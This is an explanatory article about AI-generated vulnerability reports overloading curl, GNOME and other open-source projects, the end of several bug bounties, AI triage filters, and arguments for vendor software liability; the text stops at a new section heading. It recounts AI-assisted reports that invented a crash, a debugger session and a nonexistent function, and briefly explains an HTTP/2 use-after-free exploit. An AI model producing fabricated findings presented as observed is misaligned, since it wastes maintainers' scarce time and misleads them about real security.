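# AI-generated bug reports, overloaded open-source maintainers and software vendor liability

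## How AI-generated reports overloaded curl, 2024 to 2026

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and build into other programs, and most commercial software contains a good deal of it. Its maintainers review changes, publish releases and answer reports of problems, often without pay. Some of those reports concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to do harm. Since about 2024, people have increasingly used AI systems to write vulnerability reports. Maintainers first complained that the reports were false. By 2026 they were complaining that many were true and that there were too many to handle.

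Both complaints matter to an older argument about software liability, a legal duty on software suppliers to pay for the harm their products' defects cause. If AI makes flaws easy to find, vendors, the businesses that sell software, have less excuse for shipping them. But much of the checking and fixing happens upstream, in projects that write components and sell nothing. Vendors, downstream, build those components into their products. One such upstream project, curl, has an unusually full record of that work because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published his counts of reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, throughout.

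### How curl handles a security report

curl is a command-line program that transfers data over the internet, and libcurl is the same machinery packaged as a library for other programs to use. It grew out of a download tool of a little over 100 lines that a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, posted online in November 1996. Stenberg soon took it over. In Stenberg's *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026) he estimates that libcurl now runs in thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, printers, medical devices and much else. No company or foundation owns the project. Stenberg works on it full time, on money from businesses that buy support contracts. His colleagues on the seven-person security team mostly do not, and he has written that they may have only three hours a week to give.

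A reporter submits a suspected vulnerability privately, for most of this period through the HackerOne reporting platform. The security team then triages it by checking whether the behaviour is real and whether it is a security problem, and if so rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical. If the team confirms the vulnerability, someone has to write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw, write an advisory, and assign a CVE, the public identifier that prompts users to check their software and update. The details normally stay secret until the fixed version is out, a period known as the embargo. curl's advisory for CVE-2026-11352 (2026), a flaw affecting HTTP/3 transfers, records a case that went smoothly. The report came in on 5 June 2026, Stefan Eissing wrote the patch, and curl released the fix and the advisory together on 24 June.

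A decision not to issue a CVE can take months to settle. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) describes a bug in how curl matched hostnames that begin with a dot, which DNS does not allow. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but declined to give it a CVE, partly because every CVE for such widely used software creates work for security teams worldwide. In February the reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons, asked again in May and June, and then agreed with curl.

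Maintainers have to triage a false report even though it never reaches the later stages, and the more convincing it looks, the longer triage takes. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that each report occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or between one and a half and twelve hours of work in total. A reporter can now produce such a report with a prompt. Stenberg said in a talk at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels, that before AI, finding something to report took the reporter time and effort too (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026).

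### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025 the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) submitted *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and a stream is one of several transfers that share a connection. The report claimed that a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring that streams 3 and 7 depend on each other.

The report came with everything a triager would want. It included a patch for some server software, a program that fills curl's memory with the letter A and then sends the loop, and a script to launch the attack. It also included a session from GDB, a debugger that halts a program and displays its memory, showing a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers held the value 0x4141414141414141, which is the letter A repeated eight times and what an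 engineer would look for as proof that the attacker's data had got in. The report ended with a rule for detecting the attack and a risk rating of "High".

Stenberg explains in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that none of it was real: the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. In hindsight, the text has a few giveaways. It lists the crash under "Expected Output" rather than as something anyone observed, and the patch's file version identifiers, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look typed rather than computed. But a sloppy write-up can still describe a real flaw, so somebody has to check whether the function and the crash exist. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had wasted "far too much time" doing so.

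Maintainers call this a slop report: AI-generated, professional in appearance, and about a flaw that does not exist.

### False reports and the end of the bounty

From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. The Internet Bug Bounty, a separate scheme that was later paused, funded it for most of those years. By 2024 it paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

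Stenberg first complained about AI on 2 January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Of the 415 reports the bounty had brought in by then, 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the remaining two thirds identified no real problem. Such junk reports had been quick to dismiss, but now they were getting better written. One reporter had used Google's chatbot Bard to falsely claim that the code changes for a serious, still secret flaw had leaked. Another, on 28 December 2023, described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times within nineteen minutes, found nothing, questioned the reporter, got invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. But he wrote in the same post that he expected AI tools to find real flaws eventually,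 and thought a small human check would improve them a great deal.

In autumn 2024 he still called the bounty an undisputed success. It had drawn 477 reports in five and a half years, and 73 of them were real vulnerabilities.

In 2025, two days after the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to state whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. According to *cURL maintainer* (heise, 2025), he added that curl had yet to see one valid report made with AI help. By July, submissions were averaging about two a week, with eight in the most recent week, and about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities. By Stenberg's own figures for the time spent on each report, eight reports would take between 12 and 96 hours of people's time.

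Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 submissions as AI slop. Roughly three quarters were neither recognisable slop nor vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too and that they were hiding their use of it better. This seems plausible but can't be confirmed from the counts, and about two thirds of the programme's reports were already junk before chatbots. It is clearer that the number of reports rose while the share of real ones fell sharply.

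None of the countermeasures solved the problem. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the disclosure question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He repeatedly rejected suggestions to charge reporters an entrance fee, because it would shut out some people who had found real flaws, and handling international payments and refunds would create more work.

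On 26 January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on the 31st. The programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. Its confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that the project accepts as real vulnerabilities, had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. Stenberg did not blame AI alone. He thought the easy finds might have run out and human reporters had become worse and more argumentative. He suspected that the prospect of money had drawn many of the reports. HackerOne's figures cast some doubt on this, since report volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. He left open why curl was more affected.

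### Accurate reports, and too many of them

The effect of ending rewards is hard to tell because curl moved its reporting channel in the same week from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. In early February Stenberg thought the early data suggested little effect. Later that month the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially", but he could not tell whether ending rewards or moving to GitHub was the cause. GitHub proved unsuitable because it emailed out the full text of secret reports and gave the team no way to publish the false ones. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the number of reports rose again, but this time the reports were good.

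Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) reports about twice the 2025 volume of reports and a confirmation rate of 15 to 16%, level with 2024 or slightly above it. A much larger share of the rest now described genuine bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI. Better tools and more careful users seem a likelier explanation for the improvement than the end of the bounty, since people were still using AI and now did so without pay, but too much changed in those few weeks for anyone to be sure.

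Before this, Stenberg had objected to people who passed on a chatbot's output without checking it, not to AI itself. *A curl 2025 review*, his summary of that year, says that slop reports had increased sharply, but also credits AI-powered analysers, mainly those of the firms ZeroPath and Aisle, with several hundred bug fixes. At FOSDEM he said that such tools, unlike older ones, can detect when a comment doesn't match the code beneath it, when code departs from a protocol's specification, and when curl relies on a wrong assumption about another project's library. They had found more than 100 bugs in curl that compiler warnings, audits and fuzzing (running a program on large amounts of malformed input) had all missed. He was less impressed by AI-written patches.

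Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, about a scan in May 2026, shows the same mixed attitude. The month before, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, citing its skill at finding security flaws, and was offering open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but did not receive access, so someone who had it ran the scan for him. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of investigation, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. A separate set of about twenty bugs contained hardly any false alarms.

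Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He also wrote that AI analysers now find security flaws significantly better than any traditional tool, and that projects that don't use them are leaving those flaws for attackers. The scan is weak evidence about Mythos in particular, because curl is only one codebase and other AI tools had already searched it, leading to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges both points.

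By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure* (2026), not long after the scan, curl was receiving more than one report per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Accurate reports also take more work than slop. In his October slides, Stenberg estimated hours to days per issue, mostly spent deciding whether a real defect is also a vulnerability. The fix is usually quick after that. The team also received duplicates, because several people would run the same tools on the same code. Halfway through one release cycle, it had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, a record for the project. Stenberg, who describes a fifty-hour week as typical, was working more than that, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but he did not expect them to do so.

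The curl team therefore accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from paying support customers, and called the pause the "summer of bliss". In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg says it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers reviewed neglected contributions, tidied documentation and took holidays. Curl issues its own CVEs, and the rules for organisations that do so require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Nobody bought a support contract to get around the pause, which Stenberg took to mean that commercial users were not worried. They may just as easily not have noticed, or have counted on curl to resume in August. Stenberg wrote that nobody could know yet whether attackers had gained from the pause.

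### The HTTP/2 flaw and the move to public handling

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the worst curl vulnerability in years. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches critical open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* explains how it works. The attack starts when someone uses curl to upload a file to a hostile server over HTTP/2, which runs several transfers through one connection. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response, and cancels the transfer while keeping the connection open. curl cleans up but keeps a pointer to its record of that transfer in memory. The application then frees the record, which makes the memory available for other uses. While shutting down, curl sets aside space for incoming data. That space can include the same memory, which the server's data then fills. curl follows the old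 pointer, treats the server's data as its own record, and may run code chosen by the attacker.

The attack needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes, a particular sequence of memory allocations that differs from system to system, and a payload of no more than about 23 bytes. Stenberg considers a plain crash much more likely, so the team graded the flaw high rather than critical. It was still the first high-severity CVE in curl since October 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed the flaw along with twenty-one lesser vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the report and its working demonstration "awesome".

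This fits poorly with his verdict in May, when the Mythos scan had found no memory-safety flaws. But his post does not date the faulty code, so that code may have been added after the scan.

One report like that justifies a lot of triage, but over the last few years the team had been able to quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity. On 20 October Stenberg announced that from the 26th, reporters would have to file suspected low and medium vulnerabilities publicly, as ordinary GitHub issues. Only high and critical ones would stay private. He wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers were all overloaded, and that handling minor vulnerabilities publicly would at least let outsiders help assess and fix them. The drawback is that attackers learn of these flaws somewhat earlier. The team had considered ignoring low-severity reports, but if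 curl refuses a CVE to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it.

Some readers kept advising Stenberg to "ignore the slop". Two days later, he replied that slop reports had practically vanished since the spring, and that he no longer used the word because the reports were typically correct, though far too long. All of the hundreds that had arrived in recent months had involved AI to some degree. No law obliges an open-source project to fix its flaws. Stenberg said he did so for the safety of curl's users, the project's reputation, and the support contracts he and a few colleagues sell.

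By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had brought in from April 2019 to July 2025.

Another 45 claims arrived on 5 November in one automated email, the first batch from OSS Scanner, in which curl maintainer Max Dymond had enrolled the project the week before. It listed one claimed vulnerability of medium severity and 44 of low severity, plus 23 ordinary bugs in a separate list. Stenberg filed the 45 on GitHub one at a time over several days, to spare the team. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last claim came with a suggested patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

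The confirmation rate, 11%, was below the average for the year, but curl had by then raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, so the figures are not quite comparable. Forty-one of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something that needed fixing, compared with about a third of reports in 2024. Most of these were defects that no user had ever run into, and eleven were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote. He noted that curl had joined the service willingly, but said it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial.

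## Other projects and the bug bounty platforms

Overwhelmed maintainers are more likely to write about their workload than maintainers who are coping, so accounts like Stenberg's can't show how common the problem is. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample of 120,918 public bug reports, filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in the Linux kernel and 100 projects drawn at random from 376 popular and active projects on GitHub. A language model labelled each report for how the reporter had used AI, how complete the report was and what the maintainers decided. A second model repeated the labelling, and three people settled the cases where the labels differed.

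### What the public record shows

The share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of these, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. Reports of bugs discovered by AI were much rarer but grew faster, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The total number of reports stayed roughly level, so the flood Stenberg describes does not appear in these public trackers.

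The improvement he describes appears among AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, where the share accepted as valid rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. But the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so the trend covers only about half of the recent ones. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as the rest.

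Maintainers rejected 23.53% of explicitly AI-generated reproducers (code or instructions meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of others. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its true size is very uncertain because the first figure represents only eight rejections out of 34 reproducers.

Many AI-discovered bugs got no response. Maintainers replied to fewer than a fifth of the reports within 30 days, and 96 of the 160 reports that projects closed within 90 days had no clear verdict. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a possible flaw that no user has run into, especially if nobody is available to answer questions about it.

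The researchers then submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs. They reran every reproducer on the latest version of the software, had people check the claims, and answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the 53, or 70%, when the paper was written, compared with 26% of the AI-discovered reports in the main data. Part of that gap is probably because these bugs were found by fuzzing, which produces an actual failure to show the maintainer. Still, the result fits Stenberg's early guess that a small human check would greatly improve AI reports.

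The study cannot measure the load on security teams, because projects usually take vulnerability reports privately and the researchers saw only public ones. They could also count AI use only where a reporter disclosed it or a maintainer suspected it. The study's 8.3% figure is therefore compatible with curl's experience that practically every security report now involves AI.

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers suggests that the problem is worst for large projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of projects with over 50 contributors judged nearly a third of incoming code changes to be low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. They also reported the fastest growth in submissions and ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work. But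 the survey asked about code changes, not vulnerability reports, and its "low quality or AI-generated" category combines good AI-written code with bad code of any origin.

### Python, FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and GNOME

Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python programming language, warned in December 2024 about slop reports, which at the time typically looked credible and took real effort to refute. By February 2026, he was complaining about their length. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* (Larson, 2026) describes reports as long as a blog post, with more than five headings, which take longer to assess whether or not the vulnerability is genuine.

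The developers of FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project whose code plays and converts video in many products, complained publicly in late 2025 that Google was using AI to find flaws in their code and reporting them without patches. The flaws were real, including one in a decoder for the video format of a 1990s computer game. The developers argued that a company with Google's resources, which uses FFmpeg itself, should send fixes or money along with its findings. Google now does some of this. When OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, finds a vulnerability, an AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. Google concedes that many AI-generated patches have taken maintainers more effort to review than they were worth.

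Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that AI submissions had changed from junk to "real reports". The kernel's maintainers responded by immediately disclosing issues that AI seems to have found, reasoning that attackers presumably know about them already. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked security reports for the GNOME desktop, describes this rule in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026). He considers it extreme, and unkind to maintainers who may feel pressured to rush out a fix.

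GNOME instead cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. Catanzaro had noticed that its maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never fixed it, so the remaining weeks of secrecy achieved nothing. GNOME's CVE count has risen about as steeply as curl's. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) counts 13 CVEs for flaws reported in 2023, 97 for 2025 and 141 for the first nine months of 2026. He attributes most of the increase to AI and some to maintainers getting better at flagging security issues.

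The volume of AI-generated reports varies even within GNOME. In a June comment under *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), Catanzaro wrote that only one GNOME project, the image editor GIMP, was then receiving a high volume of them. Its developers were not complaining, he added, because the reports were all good apart from the duplicates. Some prominent projects share curl's situation, but not every project is overwhelmed.

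### Why bounties stopped

Slop accounts for some of the bug bounties that closed or stopped paying after curl's did, though press coverage has tended to blame it for all of them. Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, told reporters that submissions had more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false or of low quality. In April the software company Nextcloud suspended payments, citing a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud still takes reports, but heise's *Due to AI* says that reporters must now verify each finding by hand and prove it with screenshots.

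Google restricted its rewards for flaws in its own open-source software twice in 2026. In March, complaining of hallucinated attacks and of bugs with little effect on security, it began requiring stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under the programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026)). Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026) conflicts with that explanation, suggesting that Google had to stop because AI had become so good at helping people find bugs. Google still accepts reports about the software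 supply chain and promises an update in early 2027.

Accurate reports led the Internet Bug Bounty to pause new submissions from 27 March 2026. HackerOne ran the scheme with funding from software companies, and it had once paid for curl's rewards. HackerOne explained that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The scheme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Eighty per cent of the money went to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. That split makes little sense if finding flaws is easy and fixing them is the bottleneck.

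Node.js lost its bounty because of the pause. Node.js runs JavaScript on servers, and its volunteer maintainers have no budget for rewards. The project says in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that the decision was not its own and that it still accepts and triages reports as before. HackerOne's figures from January, which Stenberg had cited, showed no surge in reports to Node.js, so the project seems to have lost its bounty because of a problem that other projects were having.

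GNOME's bounty, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency sponsored, suffered from both problems. It covered only three libraries but drew 150 reports in 2025 and another 122 in less than two months of 2026, when Catanzaro asked for it to end. Of 298 reports in total, Catanzaro and the platform's professional triagers accepted 71, closed 30 as duplicates and rejected 197. Yet he writes that many of the rejected reports identified real security problems, and that many of the accepted ones needed several rounds of correction. He had suspected that one of the libraries, libsoup, was insecure, but not that it had so many flaws. Reports kept arriving even as he repeatedly narrowed the programme's scope. The bounty paid €183,900 in total, with the last award made in October, more than seven months after the last report.

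Catanzaro also says that people send much better AI-generated reports when no money is offered. GNOME's evidence for this is imperfect, because AI tools have improved since its bounty ended in February 2026. Google's second restriction is stronger evidence, because in October its programme still paid and was getting mostly invalid reports, while slop had practically vanished from curl's unpaid programme. People reporting to either programme could use the same tools. "Not valid" may include genuine bugs that don't affect security, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Even so, it is better evidence than curl's own figures for Stenberg's suspicion that rewards attracted bad reports.

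Google has lowered its rewards for Chrome and raised them for Android, where it now favours flaws that AI has more trouble finding (SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). In March, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together committed $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports, according to The Daily Perspective's *Big Tech funds rescue for overwhelmed open source maintainers* (2026). The sum is modest for six such companies, but it is over eight times what the Internet Bug Bounty had awarded since 2012.

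### Filters and reputation scores

The bounty platforms have also turned to AI to sort reports. HackerOne sells customers what it calls "agentic validation", and Bugcrowd has changed its submission rules and detection systems to prioritize verified findings.

It is unclear how well such filters work. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2025) tested language models on 9,942 published HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. It accepted most reports that merely looked like real vulnerabilities, which are the ones triagers need help with. Results improved when the researchers supplied a list of reviewers' reasons for rejecting reports. GPT-5 is now an old model, and it judged only the text of each report. A system that can run the attack and see whether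 it works should do better, so the study is weak evidence about the platforms' current filters.

A filter can also reject genuine reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a security mailing list in May 2026, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that the flaw then goes unfixed, and doubted that a model could recognise its own hallucinations.

HackerOne also scores reporters on their past record, and programmes can use the scores to restrict who may submit. Human reviewers already seem to consider reputation. When Zheng and colleagues compared nearly identical reports with different outcomes, the reporters with higher reputations tended to fare better. Minimum scores would stop some careless beginners, but they would also stop newcomers with real findings. Stenberg made the same objection to an entrance fee. Minimum scores would also let through some bad reports from experienced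 researchers. Ross McKerchar, head of security at the firm Sophos, told the Financial Times that such researchers were submitting bad reports too, because AI agents had misled them.

### Whether maintainers may ignore reports

Maintainers disagree about what they owe the people who send these reports. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of Google's Go programming language, had long taught new team members that they could ignore ordinary bug reports but not vulnerability reports. He reasoned that someone who reported a vulnerability privately gave the team a rare insight and time to fix the flaw before attackers learned of it, so the project owed that person a prompt investigation and credit.

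Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that a reporter's findings and secrecy are no longer worth much. Maintainers can run the same models as the reporters and get much the same list of possible flaws. Attackers can run them too, so keeping a report secret protects users less than it did. Finding out which flaws are real is now the scarce work, and a stranger can't help much with it because the maintainer has to check the stranger's work anyway. He concludes that maintainers may protect users better by triaging their own findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones. Days earlier he had argued that curl's summer pause went too far, but by the time he wrote the post he no longer had an argument against it.

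Much of this depends on whether outsiders find only what anyone could find. Duplicate reports at curl and GIMP suggest that they often do. But an outsider reported curl's worst recent flaw after other AI tools had already searched the code. At GNOME, human auditors found two ways to break out of Flatpak, a system that isolates applications from the rest of the computer, and Catanzaro doubts that AI would have found them. A maintainer who ignored the inbox would mostly miss duplicates and trivia, but occasionally a flaw like these. The curl project handles only suspected serious flaws privately, which seems to suit that mixture better than treating every report alike.

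Secrecy also has drawbacks, since only a few people can work on a secret fix. Bachmeyer argues that when several people report the same flaw, that may be a reason to drop the embargo, because an attacker could easily find it next. The sole volunteer maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, had stopped honouring embargoes before Valsorda wrote. According to OSnews, he considered them unpaid work that mostly benefits large technology companies.

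Catanzaro insists more firmly than Valsorda that projects should accept vulnerability reports. Several GNOME projects ban AI-generated text in bug reports. He argues that nearly all vulnerability reports now contain some, so the ban amounts to refusing them altogether and leaves the flaws to attackers who scan the code themselves. He thinks projects that keep the ban should leave GNOME's code-hosting site, and that GNOME should stop depending on them. But he is as relaxed as Valsorda about acting on reports, and does not think volunteers have to fix what they receive or treat it as more urgent than other bugs. Fixing flaws for big companies that contribute nothing back is "basically free labor", he writes, and each volunteer must decide whether to provide it.

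Maintainers who replied to Catanzaro's June post thought he had missed the point of the bans. One compared AI reports to a denial-of-service attack and said a project cannot accept only the good ones, because it has no time to separate them from the rest. Another objected that this sorting is itself unpaid labour, which a volunteer may decline. Catanzaro answered that most GNOME projects were getting few reports, which is a fair answer for GNOME at that time but would not have helped him in February, when he closed the bounty himself.

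Some of Catanzaro's critics would accept AI findings if a person had understood them and written them up. He thinks this is unrealistic, because someone with a hundred findings will publish them elsewhere or move on to another project rather than rewrite them all. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a compromise: require that a person has tested the finding and will answer questions about it, whether or not AI wrote the text.

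Projects that refuse AI reports may also face pressure from Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users. After GNOME announced that it would stop forwarding reports to such projects, Aaron (2026) suggested on a mailing list that distributions should consider withdrawing security support from the projects' software.

Catanzaro has stopped tracking new security reports for GNOME, which he had done since 2020 with support from the Linux vendor Red Hat. Nobody had volunteered to replace him by October. He had requested GNOME's CVEs himself, and he expects their number to fall drastically.

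## The case that cheap discovery should raise vendors' obligations

If volunteers are free to leave flaws unfixed, as Catanzaro thinks, someone else has to protect users, and the obvious candidate is the vendor that sold them the software. Vendors have mostly not had to pay for the harm caused by flaws in their products. One reason for this leniency is that flaws were hard to find and every large program has some. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, and the argument for greater liability is that a vendor that still doesn't look for them is careless.

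### The negligence test

American lawyers often define carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

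B < P × L

Suppose a program contains an undiscovered flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting, and the damage would be $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000. The vendor is not careless if it skips a $500,000 search by human experts, but it is careless if an AI tool can do the same search for $20,000 and it skips that. Attackers can use the same tools, so the probability may rise. At 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, twenty-five times the cost of the AI search. These figures are invented, but cheaper searches and better-equipped attackers both strengthen the case that a vendor who doesn't search is careless.

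Under the formula, the benefit of a search is only the harm it would prevent, so the vendor's tools have to find the flaws that attackers would use. The duplicate reports at curl suggest that the tools would often find them.

There is good evidence that searching for vulnerabilities has become cheaper. Besides the results at curl, Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) cites reports that Mozilla found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox with AI-assisted tools. The evidence that attackers are doing more damage is weaker. The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, tracks how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability after its discovery. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*, the average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*,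 likes the project but argues that it makes at least one significant mistake, so the site's figures need some caution. They also measure speed, and faster attacks are not necessarily more frequent or more costly.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in September in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026) that there was very little evidence of attackers using AI to damaging effect. That assessment now looks dated, because in November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. But the agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, few of them depended on flaws that only a more diligent vendor could have found.

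In an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand rejected the kind of defence a vendor might raise here, that its competitors don't run these searches either. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried one at the time, but Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Security Boulevard makes a more modest prediction, that failing to use AI security tools may be considered negligent once they are standard in the industry. It also warns that regulators may object to organisations that let such tools change their systems without enough human supervision.

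### Control over the product

Another argument for vendor liability is that the vendor chooses the components, profits from the product, and is often the only party able to repair it. Stenberg gives an example from August 2026 in *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*. A large American power infrastructure company had found a file called libcurl.dll in a Windows system folder. Its scanner reported several publicly known vulnerabilities in the file, so the company asked the curl project to replace it with the latest version.

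Stenberg had to refuse. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, and many install their own copy. Microsoft also includes curl in Windows, but it builds the library into the program itself, so this separate file must have come from another application. Only whoever built the file knew exactly how, and a differently built replacement would probably crash the application or make it misbehave. Stenberg could only advise the company to find out which application was using the file. That application's vendor would then have to supply the update.

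The power company had done what a careful customer should do, and the curl project had a newer version ready, but neither could remove the danger. The vendor could not claim that the flaws were hard to find, since an ordinary scanner detected them. The same would have been true before AI, but AI makes outdated copies a bigger problem, because every vulnerability that someone finds and curl fixes is another known flaw in every copy that a vendor has failed to update.

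Vendors have this control even without any relationship with the upstream project. Apple has shipped curl with its Mac operating system since September 2001 and decides for itself which version to include. Stenberg writes that Apple has never sponsored curl or bought support from it. He calls that Apple's right, and says the company has kept its copies reasonably up to date. Under the control argument, a vendor that does fall behind should be the one to pay, even if vendors generally behave well.

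### Who argues for vendor liability

Different people have made parts of this argument, and Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* comes closest to making all of it. It responds to the shrinking time between discovery and attack with ten demands, the first of which is to make vendors legally liable for shipping insecure products. It compares software flaws to failing brakes, for which people blame the carmaker, not the driver. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* includes Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, one of the vendors that liability would affect.

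Before AI tools were this good, Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, backed legislation to create a liability regime and blamed insecurity on poor software quality (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime'*). Her later Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Cybersecurity*, argues that companies neglect security because they rarely pay for failures, which makes unsafe design a rational business choice. It adds that rewriting decades-old code securely used to be too expensive, but AI is starting to change that. Easterly therefore wants to change vendors' incentives while defenders still have time to benefit. This extends the argument from finding flaws to repairing them, but it relies on AI-written repairs being good, and both Stenberg and Google have found many of them disappointing.

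Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who has published detailed proposals for software liability, wrote on Lawfare in February 2025 that developers should compensate businesses and other users for losses caused by flaws, as makers of other faulty products do. His argument does not depend on AI. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise companies, make a narrower prediction in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, warning that current ways of managing vulnerabilities may no longer satisfy regulators, consumers and business partners.

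### The stalled debate in the United States

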